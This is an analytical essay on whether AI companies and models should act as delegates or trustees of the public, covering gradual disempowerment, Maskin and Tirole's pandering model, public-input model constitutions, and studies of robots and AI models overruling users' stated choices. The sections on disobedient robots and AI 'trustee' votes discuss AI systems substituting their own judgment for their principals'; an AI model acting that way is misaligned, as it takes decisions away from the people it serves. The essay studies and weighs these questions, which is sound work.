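Jackson thinks the corporation is the private-law model closest to politics, because its directors act for a divided group whose members can vote them out. In an AI company, this gives the votes to the wrong people. Shareholders can remove directors who lose money, but people who own no shares have no vote, even though a dangerous model may harm them. Elected governments also rule over children and foreign residents who can't vote, so the difference is one of degree. It is still very large, because a shareholder vote leaves out nearly everyone the company's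 models affect.

### Losing the ability to take decisions back

Elections protect people from a trustee only while they can still replace the trustee and manage without one. The stronger form of the ward objection is that long reliance on stewards could make people less able to do either. Capable adults who were treated as wards could gradually come to need a guardian.

Kant described something like this wardship in *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784). People find it comfortable, he thought, to rely on a book instead of thinking and to have a doctor choose their diet, and self-appointed guardians encourage the habit. The guardians keep people from walking alone, then warn them that trying would be dangerous. John Stuart Mill made a related argument against a good despot in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). Mill thought that even if the despot managed everything well, people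 with no part in public affairs would lose interest in them, and their minds would suffer.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a more specific mechanism by which people could lose control of their economies, cultures and governments without any sudden seizure of power. It argues that institutions serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on human participation. Governments need people's taxes and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over more of this work, institutions will have less reason to serve people's interests, and people may find it harder to defend those interests by voting or spending. Losses in one area could also speed up losses in another, for example if companies that no longer needed workers used their wealth to change the law.

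Syria under the French mandate shows why it matters whether a trustee depends on the people it governs. In 1936 a weeks-long general strike forced France to negotiate a treaty of independence, though the French parliament never ratified it. France had to negotiate because Syria could not run normally without Syrian shopkeepers and workers. If machines had done most of the work, the Syrians would have been just as capable of governing themselves but would have had much less power to insist on it.

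Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control on a large scale, but nobody has yet measured a loss on that scale. They write about AI replacing people's labour and thought, which could happen as easily under a delegate as under a trustee. If voters asked a chatbot how to vote on every release, they would keep their authority but might lose the habit of judging for themselves.

Trusteeship could also leave the public's representatives less able to take over from the trustee. If a legislature leaves every release decision to a company's board for twenty years, it may end up with no staff who can interpret a safety test, and its members will never have had to argue over one. If the board then fails, the law may let the legislature take over immediately, but the legislature would have to ask the company's own staff, or its models, what to do.

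Relying on others doesn't always make people their wards. Most airline passengers can't fly a plane, but they can choose another carrier, and public investigators know enough about aircraft to find out why one crashed. The public can rely on a steward fairly safely if people outside the company keep enough skill to check its work and could take over if necessary. Jackson's division of labour may even help, because people who don't have to study every test have more time to think about what they want AI to do.

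A good guardian also prepares a child to manage without one. Article 22 made a similar promise and failed partly because it set no deadline. Anthropic has planned for its founders' departure, as KSL reported, but the plans don't include handing control to the public. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and the trust will run it once enough of them have left.

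Kant thought that people would learn to walk alone after a few falls. Some mistakes with AI could be too serious to learn from, which is the best reason for a steward to keep control of the most dangerous decisions. But most decisions don't carry that risk. Public bodies could start with decisions that are easy to reverse, such as who gets early access to a model's research tools. They would have a better chance of gaining this authority while AI companies still need people's work and money.

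## When independent officials serve the public better than accountable ones

Moving decisions from AI companies to public bodies would let voters dismiss the people who make them, directly or through a legislature. The threat of dismissal gives the public some protection against officials who ignore its interests, but it can also tempt a good official to do something popular that she believes is wrong.

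In 1950 Earl Warren, the governor of California and later Chief Justice of the United States, faced a difficult re-election campaign. His opponent was making an issue of Communist influence, and polls showed that the public was frightened. Warren proposed a law requiring all state employees to swear that they were not Communists, though he had denounced a similar oath for university teachers seven months earlier. The political economist Kenneth Shotts told Snyder (2011), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that Warren knew the law violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably not work.

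Shotts calls it pandering when an official chooses the popular action while believing that another would be better for the public. An official whom nobody can dismiss doesn't need to pander to keep her job, but the public can't remove her if she turns out to be selfish.

### A model with two decisions

The economists Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), compared three ways of making public decisions. The public can vote on each decision directly, leave it to an accountable official who must stand for re-election, or leave it to an independent official, such as a judge with a permanent post.

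Their model has two successive decisions, each a choice between two actions. One action is right, meaning that voters would prefer it if they were fully informed. Voters don't know which one that is, but one of the two looks better to them, and this is the popular action. The probability that the popular action is right, *p*, is at least one half, and it is higher for familiar questions, including questions of basic values, than for technical ones.

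The official knows which action is right. She shares the public's interests with probability *q* (π in Maskin and Tirole), in which case she prefers the right action. Otherwise, she prefers the wrong one. Voters can't tell which kind of official they have. They gain one point for each right decision, so the best possible total is 2.

Suppose first that the official cares more about keeping her job than about the first decision, and that voters won't learn how that decision turned out before they vote. If the public decides directly, it picks the popular action both times and can expect 2*p* points. If an independent official decides, she follows her own preference both times, and the public can expect 2*q*.

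An accountable official picks the popular action on her first decision because voters would otherwise dismiss her. That action is right with probability *p*. Both kinds of official pick it, so voters learn nothing about her and keep her. She faces no election after the second decision, so she follows her own preference, which is right with probability *q*. Her expected number of right decisions is therefore *p* + *q*.

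That total lies between the other two unless *p* and *q* are equal, so in this case the accountable official is never the best choice. If *q* is larger than *p*, an independent official serves the public better than either alternative. If *p* is larger, the public should decide for itself.

| Who decides | *p* = 0.6, *q* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The public directly | 1.2 | 1.6 |
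| An accountable official who panders | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| An independent official | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| An accountable official who cares more about the decision than her job | 1.63 | 1.34 |
| An accountable official whose results voters are likely to see in time | 1.8 | 1.6 |

### When elections do better

The fourth row of the table describes an official who would rather get her way on the first decision than keep her job. She doesn't pander, so voters learn something about her from her choice. They keep her if she chose the popular action and replace her if she didn't, and the expected total is *q*[1 + *q* + 2*p*(1 − *q*)]. This is always higher than the total for an independent official, because the first decision is the same and voters get a chance to remove someone who doesn't share their interests.

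With *p* at 0.6 and *q* at 0.8, the gain is tiny. The official chooses the unpopular action 44% of the time, and voters then dismiss her. About 73% of the officials dismissed this way shared the voters' interests and had made the right decision. Dismissing them is still reasonable, because a new official has a higher chance, 80%, of sharing the voters' interests.

In the second column, the public does slightly worse with this official than with one who panders. Her own preference is right only 60% of the time, while the popular action is right 80%, so pandering would have improved her first decision.

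Elections can help more if voters see the results in time. Even a selfish official may then make the right first decision, because voters will dismiss her if they find out that she made the wrong one. In that case, the first decision is certain to be right and the second is right with probability *q*, for a total of 1 + *q*. This is higher than the total for an independent official in both columns, but in the second column it only equals the total for direct voting.

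How soon the results must arrive depends on how much the official wants to stay in office. Suppose keeping her job is worth twice as much to her as getting her way on the first decision. She will make the right choice if voters have more than a 50% chance of learning the result before they vote. If the chance is below 25%, she may again do whatever is popular. Between 25% and 50%, a selfish official sometimes makes the right choice when it is also the popular one.

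### Technical decisions and important ones

Maskin and Tirole also consider an official who doesn't already know the right answer and has to work to find it. An independent official will do that work if she cares enough about the decision. An accountable one has less reason to, because she could lose her job for acting on what she learns. She has more reason to spend money on opinion polls. Maskin and Tirole conclude that technical decisions may be best left to judges or appointed officials.

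But they also conclude that elected officials should make the most important decisions, such as whether to go to war, though direct voting may be even better. On such decisions, an official may care more about being right than about being re-elected, so she is less likely to pander and voters learn more about her. Many decisions about advanced AI are both highly technical and very important, so these two conclusions conflict. An agency that tests models against limits set by elected officials would avoid the conflict.

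Independence also protects minorities. Suppose the majority wants a policy that has a 70% chance of a net gain of 1 for society, but a 30% chance of hurting a minority so badly that society loses 4 overall. If the majority decides, it adopts the policy every time and society loses 0.5 on average. An independent official who weighs both groups fairly adopts it only when it does more good than harm, for an average gain of 0.7. The advantage disappears if the official favours the majority, and an official who favours the minority would block the policy even when it was beneficial.

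### Who panders, and what voters look for

Maskin and Tirole's voters worry about whether an official shares their interests, while those in a model by Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Shotts (2001) worry about whether she is competent. In the 2001 model, an executive has information suggesting that a popular policy is bad for voters. She is more likely to pander by choosing it in a close race, since one unpopular decision could lose it, and less likely if voters will probably learn the policy's results before the election. But she can sometimes gain by choosing a policy that is both unpopular and bad for voters, so an AI company that defies public opinion is not necessarily acting on principle.

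American presidents seem to behave roughly as the model predicts. Canes-Wrone and Shotts examined 235 presidential budget proposals from 1972 to 1999. According to Newswise, presidents whose approval ratings were well above or below average were most inclined to take unpopular positions. Presidents with middling ratings, who had more to gain or lose from a single decision, stayed closer to public opinion.

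Journalists can make pandering less likely by telling voters which decisions were good, but they sometimes misjudge them. Shotts and Scott Ashworth found that voters in their model re-elect an official who makes a popular choice unless someone proves her wrong, but re-elect one who makes an unpopular choice only if someone proves her right. As Snyder explains, an official who expects mistaken criticism may therefore choose the popular action to be safe.

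In Justin Fox and Shotts's (2009) model, politicians differ in competence and in what they want. Voters who care most about competence encourage politicians to act as trustees, while those who care most about shared views encourage them to act as delegates. Voters are most likely to choose based on competence when they are fairly sure what the politicians want. They may even reward a trustee who disagrees with them, as a left-wing voter might hire a conservative accountant.

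This suggests why a public that knows little about the aims of AI companies might want the companies to follow orders, even if it admits that the companies know more about AI. A company that wants more freedom to use its own judgment would have to make its aims easier to check.

### Evidence from legislators and voters

Legislators often don't know what the public wants, though the models assume that officials do. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special legislative session in summer 2008. They then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinions.

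Because Butler and Nickerson chose the legislators at random, the difference is good evidence that the information changed votes. But one session in one state may not be typical, and most voters can form an opinion about spending.

Legislators who received the results might also have passed them on, which would have made the two groups more alike and hidden part of the effect. In *Information Spillovers*, Coppock (2015) tried to allow for this and estimated a total effect about twice as large as Butler and Nickerson had reported. He later found a coding error that had treated all the legislators as equally close in ideology. After fixing it, he published a correction (Coppock, 2016) withdrawing the claim for lack of evidence that the information had spread. The correction did not affect Butler and Nickerson's original finding.

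The experiment doesn't show why the legislators changed their votes. Some may have thought they owed it to their constituents, and others may have feared losing their seats. Butler and Nickerson conclude that legislators want to be more responsive than they usually manage to be, but their experiment didn't test whether the new votes were better for New Mexico.

Studies of American judges and regulators raise a similar difficulty. Maskin and Tirole cite Timothy Besley and Abigail Payne's finding that workers file more discrimination charges in states where judges face re-election. Besley and Stephen Coate found that consumers pay less for electricity in states that elect their regulators. Both findings suggest that elections change what officials do. But low electricity prices could mean either that regulators are protecting customers or that they are putting off grid repairs to please voters.

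Politicians may also overestimate the danger of disagreeing with voters. In Broockman and Butler's *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?*, state legislators sent letters stating their positions to some of the constituents who disagreed with them. Some letters gave detailed reasons and others hardly any. Compared with constituents who received no letter, those who did moved towards the legislator's opinion. In the version published in 2017, Broockman and Butler also reported that constituents did not think worse of legislators for taking positions the constituents had opposed. This gives a trustee more freedom than the pandering models suggest, but it also makes voters' later agreement weak evidence that the trustee was right.

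What people say they want from representatives depends on how researchers ask. In survey experiments by Laurel Harbridge and Neil Malhotra (2011), Americans generally liked the idea of a Congress in which the parties cooperate, but strong partisans preferred their own member to stick with the party. Other surveys have found that voters tend to want their representative to put the district before the country, even if they say something less selfish in principle. These preferences concern whose good a representative should serve as well as whose judgment she should use. If a survey asked only whether AI companies should serve everyone, people could therefore say yes even if they would object once their own country lost out.

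### Expertise, profit and irreversible harm

Some decisions about AI are clearly better left to an independent official. The public has little basis for judging whether a model can help a beginner make a virus, so *p* may be close to one half. A dangerous release could also look harmless through several elections, until someone started an outbreak. A politician would have little reason to spend months studying tests of the model if voters were unlikely to notice whether she had.

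The case for independence is weaker when the public can see the results quickly. If a chatbot starts giving people wrong tax advice, customers will complain within days. The case is also weaker for questions of basic values, because Maskin and Tirole expect *p* to be high for them. This is consistent with Burke's concession that the public should prevail on matters of will.

Independence is valuable only if *q*, the chance that an official shares the public's interests, is high. An AI company's need for revenue lowers *q*. If *p* is 0.6 and a company's *q* falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the company would do worse than a public vote. Its expertise would not make up for this, because in the model an official who doesn't share the public's interests uses her knowledge to pick the wrong action every time.

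*Electoral accountability and political competence* (2022) describes voters who choose a less competent politician because they expect powerful special interests to benefit from a more competent one's expertise. This is a reason to want AI expertise inside an agency that earns nothing from AI releases, as well as inside the companies.

Rivalry between companies makes the problem worse. Suppose five companies can each release a dangerous model, and each has an 80% chance of sharing the public's interests. If those chances are independent, the chance that all five share them is only about 33%. A careful company does little good by waiting if a less careful one then releases a similar model. Rivalry can also lower *q* at the careful company, because its directors may stop believing that waiting helps anyone.

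The case for accountability is also weaker when a decision could do irreversible harm. Elections help partly because voters can dismiss a bad official before she makes the next decision. Maskin and Tirole point out that this power is worth less when the first decision matters much more than the second, as when the first could cause a disaster.

They also ask when a society should let an official choose at all. Suppose a hospital can keep its old software, which is worth 0.7 points, or let a company choose between two AI systems to replace it. The right system is worth 1 point and the wrong one is worth 0. If the company has an 80% chance of choosing the right one, its choice is worth 0.8 on average, so the hospital should let it choose. But if the wrong system could kill patients and is worth -4, the average falls to 0 and the hospital should keep its old software. The company would then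 need more than a 94% chance of choosing correctly before the hospital should let it choose.

Shorter terms can increase the risk when a single wrong decision would be a catastrophe. When *q* is 0.8, an independent official who makes both decisions has a 20% chance of getting both wrong. If a second official makes the second decision, the chance that both are wrong falls to 4%, which is why Maskin and Tirole think cautious voters should prefer shorter terms. But the chance that at least one decision is wrong rises from 20% to 36%, because either official could make the mistake.

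Maskin and Tirole also think that independent officials should have less discretion than elected ones, since voters can't replace an independent official based on what they learn from her decisions. AI companies currently have wide discretion, yet they have no voters to answer to.

### Where the models don't fit

AI companies aren't independent in Maskin and Tirole's sense, even though the public doesn't elect them. Investors can replace many of their directors, so those directors may pander to investors. Maskin and Tirole cite corporate finance research which found that managers who fear a takeover or dismissal tend to choose poor investments that pay off quickly. An AI company under similar pressure might release a model early to improve its next financial results. Anthropic's trust protects some of the company's directors from this pressure, but the trustees need one another's votes to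 stay on, so they may be reluctant to upset their colleagues.

This also limits what outside testing can achieve. Maskin and Tirole favour independent evaluators, partly because an evaluator who had to please voters might pander too. But they note that better measurement helps only if the person being measured is accountable to someone. Even if an evaluator proved that a company's release decisions were consistently bad, little would change unless customers, investors or a government acted on the findings.

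In the model, voters can always replace a dismissed official with another from the same pool. There is no such pool of AI stewards, since most people able to run a company's model might work for that company or its rivals. *Challenger entry and electoral accountability* (Morrier, 2025) found that even in ordinary elections, challengers' freedom not to run can make an official's decisions better or worse, depending on the circumstances.

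Maskin and Tirole describe a system in which voters who dismiss an official make the next decision themselves in a referendum, instead of leaving it to another official. It works best when the official cares little about keeping her job and the probability that the public is right is slightly higher than the probability that she shares its interests. A government could adapt this to AI. If a company misused its power over one kind of decision, such as who gets access to a model's cyber abilities, the government could take away that power and leave the company to run the model.

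Voters in the model also know both probabilities, see which action the official chose, and know that she had the information to choose correctly. But the public may not hear about some of an AI company's decisions, and the company can influence how soon people learn the results.

Finally, the official in the model always knows the right answer, but AI companies often don't. Suppose a company has an 80% chance of sharing the public's interests and an 80% chance of reading its test results correctly. It makes the right decision if it does both (64% of the time) or neither (4%). It is therefore right 68% of the time, only a little better than a public that is right 60% of the time.

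## Delegate and trustee methods tried on AI systems

After a company releases an AI model, the model makes millions of small decisions, such as how to answer a teenager who asks about abortion or whether to write a campaign speech. The company therefore has to choose whose judgment the model should follow, which could be the public's, the user's, the company's, or the model's own judgment of what would be good for somebody.

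### A constitution from the public

Anthropic trains its models with a method called Constitutional AI, in which the company writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and the model learns by judging and correcting its own answers against the list. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write an alternative constitution. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the organizers wanted a sample that roughly matched the country by age, gender, income and geography. Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own.

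The vote took place on Polis, an open-source website for large online discussions. Revel and Pénigaud explain that Polis and similar tools identify statements that appeal to people who otherwise have little in common. This stops the biggest group from deciding the whole list, as it could if Polis only counted votes, but it also leaves out any rule that one group loves and another hates.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compared a model trained on the public's constitution with one trained on Anthropic's. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and religion, and did equally well on tests of language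 and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing to answer.

The public's model was an experiment, and its results did not bind Anthropic. The company continued to write the constitution for its commercial models. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights. Anthropic acted as what Rehfeld calls an independent delegate when it chose to follow the public in the experimental model, but it acted as a trustee for its commercial models, treating the public's principles as advice.

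### OpenAI's survey in 19 countries

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of whom were in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English, which excluded most of the world's population.

Without reading the Model Spec, each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects and explained each ranking. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec. The participants agreed with this model about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

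The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support than it seems. It measures agreement with an AI model's reading of the rules, and OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading. The model may have been partly predicting which responses people like. OpenAI also chose the requests, so the survey covered only subjects the company had thought to ask about.

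OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposals. In the first, an AI model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the Model Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher inferred that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. OpenAI did not show the participants the final proposals, so it can't be sure that it understood their views.

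The company's internal reviewers then decided what to adopt. One change they accepted, listed in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), made clear that the models may write political content for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns. The reviewers did not adopt two proposals with considerable support. Many participants wanted the models to tailor political content more closely to particular people, but OpenAI thought this would make it too easy to target voters individually on a large scale. A large share also wanted the models to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said it agreed in principle but needed more research and better safeguards first.

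Burke would probably have approved of the decision on political content. The participants had judged one response at a time, so they had little reason to consider what would happen if a campaign sent a different message to each of a million voters. Those voters had not agreed to it either. But OpenAI could have explained the risk to the participants and asked them again. Their answers would have shown whether they had overlooked the risk or weighed it differently than OpenAI did.

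OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules that override all the others. That is sensible for a rule against helping people make bombs, but it also means OpenAI decides which rules belong at the top.

### Why people prefer one answer to another

In January 2026 OpenAI published a follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), that tried to find out why the participants preferred some responses over others. It used criteria that the same participants had rated from -10, for something a response should avoid, to 10, for something it should do. Participants could also write their own criteria. After removing unusable entries, the researchers had 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria.

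Hitzig and colleagues combined the ratings in two ways. The full version keeps all the criteria, even those that conflict. For each criterion it meets, a response earns that criterion's average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. The total is then divided by the highest possible score. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so a criterion that 16 people rated at 5 on average counts the same as one that a single person wrote and rated at 10. The shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict. The researchers acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

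Choosing between these versions means deciding how much a minority should count. Even a company that wanted only to obey humanity would have to make that decision, which is a small example of why it is difficult to take instructions from humanity.

The researchers tested the scores on 982 people, 297 of whom were new to the study. Given two responses, an individual preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's average ranking for about 75% of the pairs. They therefore predicted the group's preferences better than an individual member's, and a model that followed them would often disappoint the person using it.

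One of the requests came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the shorter list of criteria, the response should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, keep a neutral tone and give no personal opinions. A parent whose religion teaches otherwise would get a response that followed the participants' views instead of the parent's. Some people would think this is right, for the child's sake. But a model that acts as the public's delegate is not the user's delegate, and it may seem more like a guardian to a user who disagrees with the public.

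OpenAI used the scores to compare its models and did not commit to raising them. Hitzig and colleagues stress that a higher score isn't always better, because the participants' criteria may conflict with principles such as safety or intellectual freedom.

### Models that follow their users

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to the rules, and a group of staff from different departments has the final say. Public input is one source of proposals, along with problems that staff notice and the needs of new products. Because staff decide which proposals to adopt, OpenAI is still a trustee in its dealings with the public.

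OpenAI wants its models to behave more like delegates, following a chain of command that runs from OpenAI to the developers who build products with the models and then to users. A few fixed rules, such as the one against helping someone make a bomb, apply whatever a user wants. Most other rules are defaults that a user can change. For example, a model will generally make fun of a user who asks it to, despite a default against abuse.

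OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as its own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It argues that if its models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be settling moral questions for a very large number of people. This is a good argument against making a model a trustee, because a popular model would repeat a mistaken view in millions of conversations, while a member of Parliament who is mistaken has only one vote in several hundred.

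The arrangement resembles the limited form of the delegate model, in which the public sets a few fixed prohibitions, except that here OpenAI sets them. The company's judgment also affects people who never encounter a prohibition, because OpenAI chooses the defaults and many users will never change them. Following the user's instructions also doesn't protect anyone else. If a landlord asks for help writing a harsh but legal letter to a tenant, the instructions come from the landlord, and the tenant isn't part of the conversation.

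### When disobedience might serve people better

In *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli and colleagues studied a robot that takes orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose a woman tells a robot to book the cheapest flight, which involves a night in an airport, but her past choices show that she would pay more to avoid that. An obedient robot would book the cheapest flight anyway. Milli and colleagues showed mathematically that a robot can serve her better by working out her underlying preferences from her orders than by following each order literally.

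The advantage depends on the robot having an accurate model of what she cares about. If it cannot represent her fear of small planes, it may overrule an order that was right. Milli and colleagues therefore concluded that robots should sometimes disobey but lean towards obedience. Their robot is a modest kind of trustee, because it judges only how to get what the woman wants, not what she ought to want.

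In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wished to be. It would act where those improved wishes agreed. Like a trustee, the AI would use its own judgment, but it would do so to find out what people themselves would decide, as a delegate might hope to.

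Nobody could check the answer, just as nobody can check a guardian's claim that a ward would agree if she understood. By contrast, the woman would tell the robot that it had booked the wrong flight.

According to *OpenAI x DFT*, OpenAI funded a trial in which 500 people, chosen to represent the American population, discussed the values that should guide a chatbot in difficult cases, such as a request for advice about abortion. Participants then judged which values were wiser than others, and the organizers gave more weight to the values judged wiser than to those that were merely popular. *What are human values* (2024) argues that values gathered on a large scale may guide a model better than the instructions of its user, who may not know everything that matters in the situation.

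The participants, not the company, decided what counted as wise, which answers part of the objection to Yudkowsky's proposal. But the woman asking about an abortion is the one who has to live with the decision, and she might have values that few of the 500 would call wise.

### An AI model that votes for someone

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an AI model judges what would be good for a person instead of predicting how that person would vote. A computational linguistics conference published the study in March 2026.

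The researchers had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents) and write a biography of each. One was Carlos Ramirez, a 29-year-old manager from San Diego who goes to church, votes Democrat and lives with his younger brother.

The voters were given two sets of policies. The first covered contested topics, on which experts have no consensus. Fulay and colleagues write that they chose fifteen of these, but their results cover ten, including abortion, immigration and the minimum wage. The second set covered five topics on which experts largely agree: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination. Each policy had two opposite wordings, such as one for more immigration and one for less.

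The researchers tested four models: Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each model first gave its own answer on every policy, with no voter specified. The researchers called this answer the model's default.

For the delegate votes, they gave the model a biography and asked questions such as "How would this person vote on the given issue?" For the trustee votes, they asked it to score from 0 to 100 how good each result would be for the voter. In one version, the model gave a short-term score *S* and a long-term score *L* for a yes vote, and another pair for a no vote. A formula combined each pair:

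*U* = (1 − *w*)*S* + *wL*

Here *w* is the weight on the long term, from 0 to 1. The trustee votes yes if *U* is higher for yes than for no, and otherwise votes no.

In the other version, the model gave a score for each of six five-year periods, *u*₀ to *u*₅, and later periods counted for less:

*U* = *u*₀ + *du*₁ + *d*²*u*₂ + *d*³*u*₃ + *d*⁴*u*₄ + *d*⁵*u*₅

If *d* is 1, all thirty years count equally. If *d* is 0.5, the first five years count slightly more than the other twenty-five combined. Fulay and colleagues use α for both settings, but a high α favours the short term in the first formula and the long term in the second.

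Maria, one of the invented Republicans, manages an arts organization and looks after her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude voted against universal health care because it expected her to prefer private insurance and limited government. As her trustee, it scored a yes vote at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no vote at 75 and 50. With these scores, the trustee's vote changes from no to yes once the weight on the long term passes 0.5. At a weight of 0.25, no wins by 68.75 to 58.75, and at 0.75, yes wins by 66.25 to 56.25.

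Margaret, another Republican, is in poor health and supports her daughter and grandchildren. As her delegate, GPT-4o voted against a government pension for everyone over 65. As her trustee, it scored a yes vote at 85 and 90 and a no vote at 50 and 40, so yes wins however the two scores in each pair are weighted. The vote changed because the researchers asked what she would gain instead of what she would choose, not because the model looked further ahead.

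### How far the votes moved

On contested policies, the trustee votes that gave the most weight to the long term matched the models' defaults more often than the delegate votes did.

| Votes on contested policies | Delegate votes that matched the default | Trustee votes that matched the default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
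| Republican voters | 19% | 62% |
| Independent voters | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic voters | 92% | 86% |
| Incomes under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Incomes over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The defaults were more often liberal than conservative, and Republican voters moved by far the most. Although only 36 of the 100 voters were Republicans, they accounted for more than the whole net increase, because Democrats moved slightly the other way. Across the four models, average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. With the opposite wording, opposition to reducing immigration rose from about 70% to 88%.

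The trustee votes also moved towards the experts on the other five topics. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87% among Republican voters and from 79% to 88% among low-income voters.

Fulay and colleagues conclude that designers of such systems face a trade-off. A trustee makes better-informed decisions where experts agree, but imposes the model's own opinions where they don't. A delegate preserves the voter's autonomy, but also repeats the voter's mistakes.

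### Better judgment or the model's own opinions

Both sides of this trade-off may have the same cause. On the five expert topics, the models' defaults matched the experts' position in 39 of 40 cases. A trustee that only drifted towards its default opinions would therefore look well informed about fluoride and biased about immigration. The experiment can't distinguish this drift from better reasoning.

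A test to distinguish them would need policies on which the model's default was wrong. Researchers could, for example, train a model to believe that fluoride in water is dangerous and then ask it to act as a trustee. If its votes moved towards expert opinion, it would be using evidence about the voter's welfare. If they moved towards its false belief, anyone who controlled its training could decide what it thought was good for people. Fulay and colleagues warn that widespread use of AI trustees could give the companies that supply them a great deal of power.

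Some of the movement may have come from how the researchers defined a person's interests. Several of the contested policies, such as free housing for homeless people and a higher minimum wage, give money or services to poor people. A model that scores the benefit to a poor voter could reasonably favour these policies without political bias. But Margaret might oppose a pension that would help her because she thinks it unfair to the taxpayers who would fund it. The trustee in this experiment considered only one voter at a time, whereas Burke's trustee would have considered those taxpayers too.

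The smaller models also often voted for both a proposal and its opposite. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini voted to allow genetically modified food every time and to ban it 97% of the time. Claude Haiku always voted for a universal pension, but voted 72% of the time for people to earn their pensions individually instead. Over the ten contested policies, GPT-4o mini's agreement with its defaults rose from 63% to 94% with the original wordings and fell to 51% with the opposite ones. The overall increase in agreement therefore came from voting yes more often.

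This doesn't explain the results for the larger models. Claude Sonnet's agreement with its defaults rose with both wordings, from 58% to 74% and from 57% to 70%, and so did GPT-4o's.

The invented voters are a more serious weakness. Maria isn't real, so she can't say whether Claude predicted her vote correctly or whether she would thank it for overruling her. GPT-4o may also stereotype Republicans. If the delegate votes made Republicans seem more uniform than they are, the move away from those votes would look larger than it would with real people. The immigration result gives some reason to doubt the predictions. 59% of the delegate votes favoured more immigration, but only about a quarter of Americans did in a 2025 Gallup poll. Gallup also let people choose the present level, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large.

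The models are also old now. The larger ones generally showed a bigger difference between delegate and trustee votes, so the difference might be even bigger in today's models. But companies keep changing how they train models to handle politics, so it could equally have shrunk. The study is better evidence that the choice between a delegate and a trustee can change a model's decisions than of how much it would change them now.

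### What people want from an AI adviser

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied real people, but used personal dilemmas rather than political ones. In the study, 121 adults in the United States and Britain answered a questionnaire about their values, then read advice from three AI advisers on eight dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work.

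The researchers built the advisers around each participant's answers. For example, if a participant put friends ahead of achievement, one adviser told her to go to the party for the sake of the friendship. Another told her to go because it would help her career. The third appealed to friendship but told her to stay at home.

When participants chose an adviser to consult, 40% of their choices went to the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision, and about 30% went to each of the others. This preference weakened when they considered using the advisers for new tasks, and shifted partly to the adviser that matched both their values and their decision.

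They also became less willing to use any adviser as its power increased. They chose no adviser 12% of the time when the adviser would only be consulted, and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf. Many people seem to welcome a second opinion from something that shares their values, as long as they can ignore it. This supports the delegate view that people care about keeping authority as well as getting good decisions.

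The evidence is limited because the new tasks were hypothetical. The researchers also inferred from the questionnaire which decision each participant favoured instead of asking, so some who chose the "opposite" advice may have agreed with it. Participants were also deciding only whether to hand over their own affairs. They might have been more reluctant to let an AI model decide for them if other people had voted for it, or more willing if they thought it would restrain their neighbours.

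## Mixed models: independent judgment with a duty to answer for it

People can ignore an AI adviser, but they can't individually opt out of the effects of a dangerous model, so somebody has to decide for everyone. Several political theorists have looked for ways to let a representative use her own judgment while giving the people she represents something in return, such as an explanation, a say in who decides or the power to stop her.

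### Pitkin's rule for conflicts

Pitkin thought a representative should respond to people's wishes while promoting their interest. When the two conflict, she argued in *The Concept of Representation*, a representative should not normally oppose what people have clearly said they want. A representative may do so for a good reason that concerns the people's own interest, but then owes them an explanation of why what they want would not be good for them.

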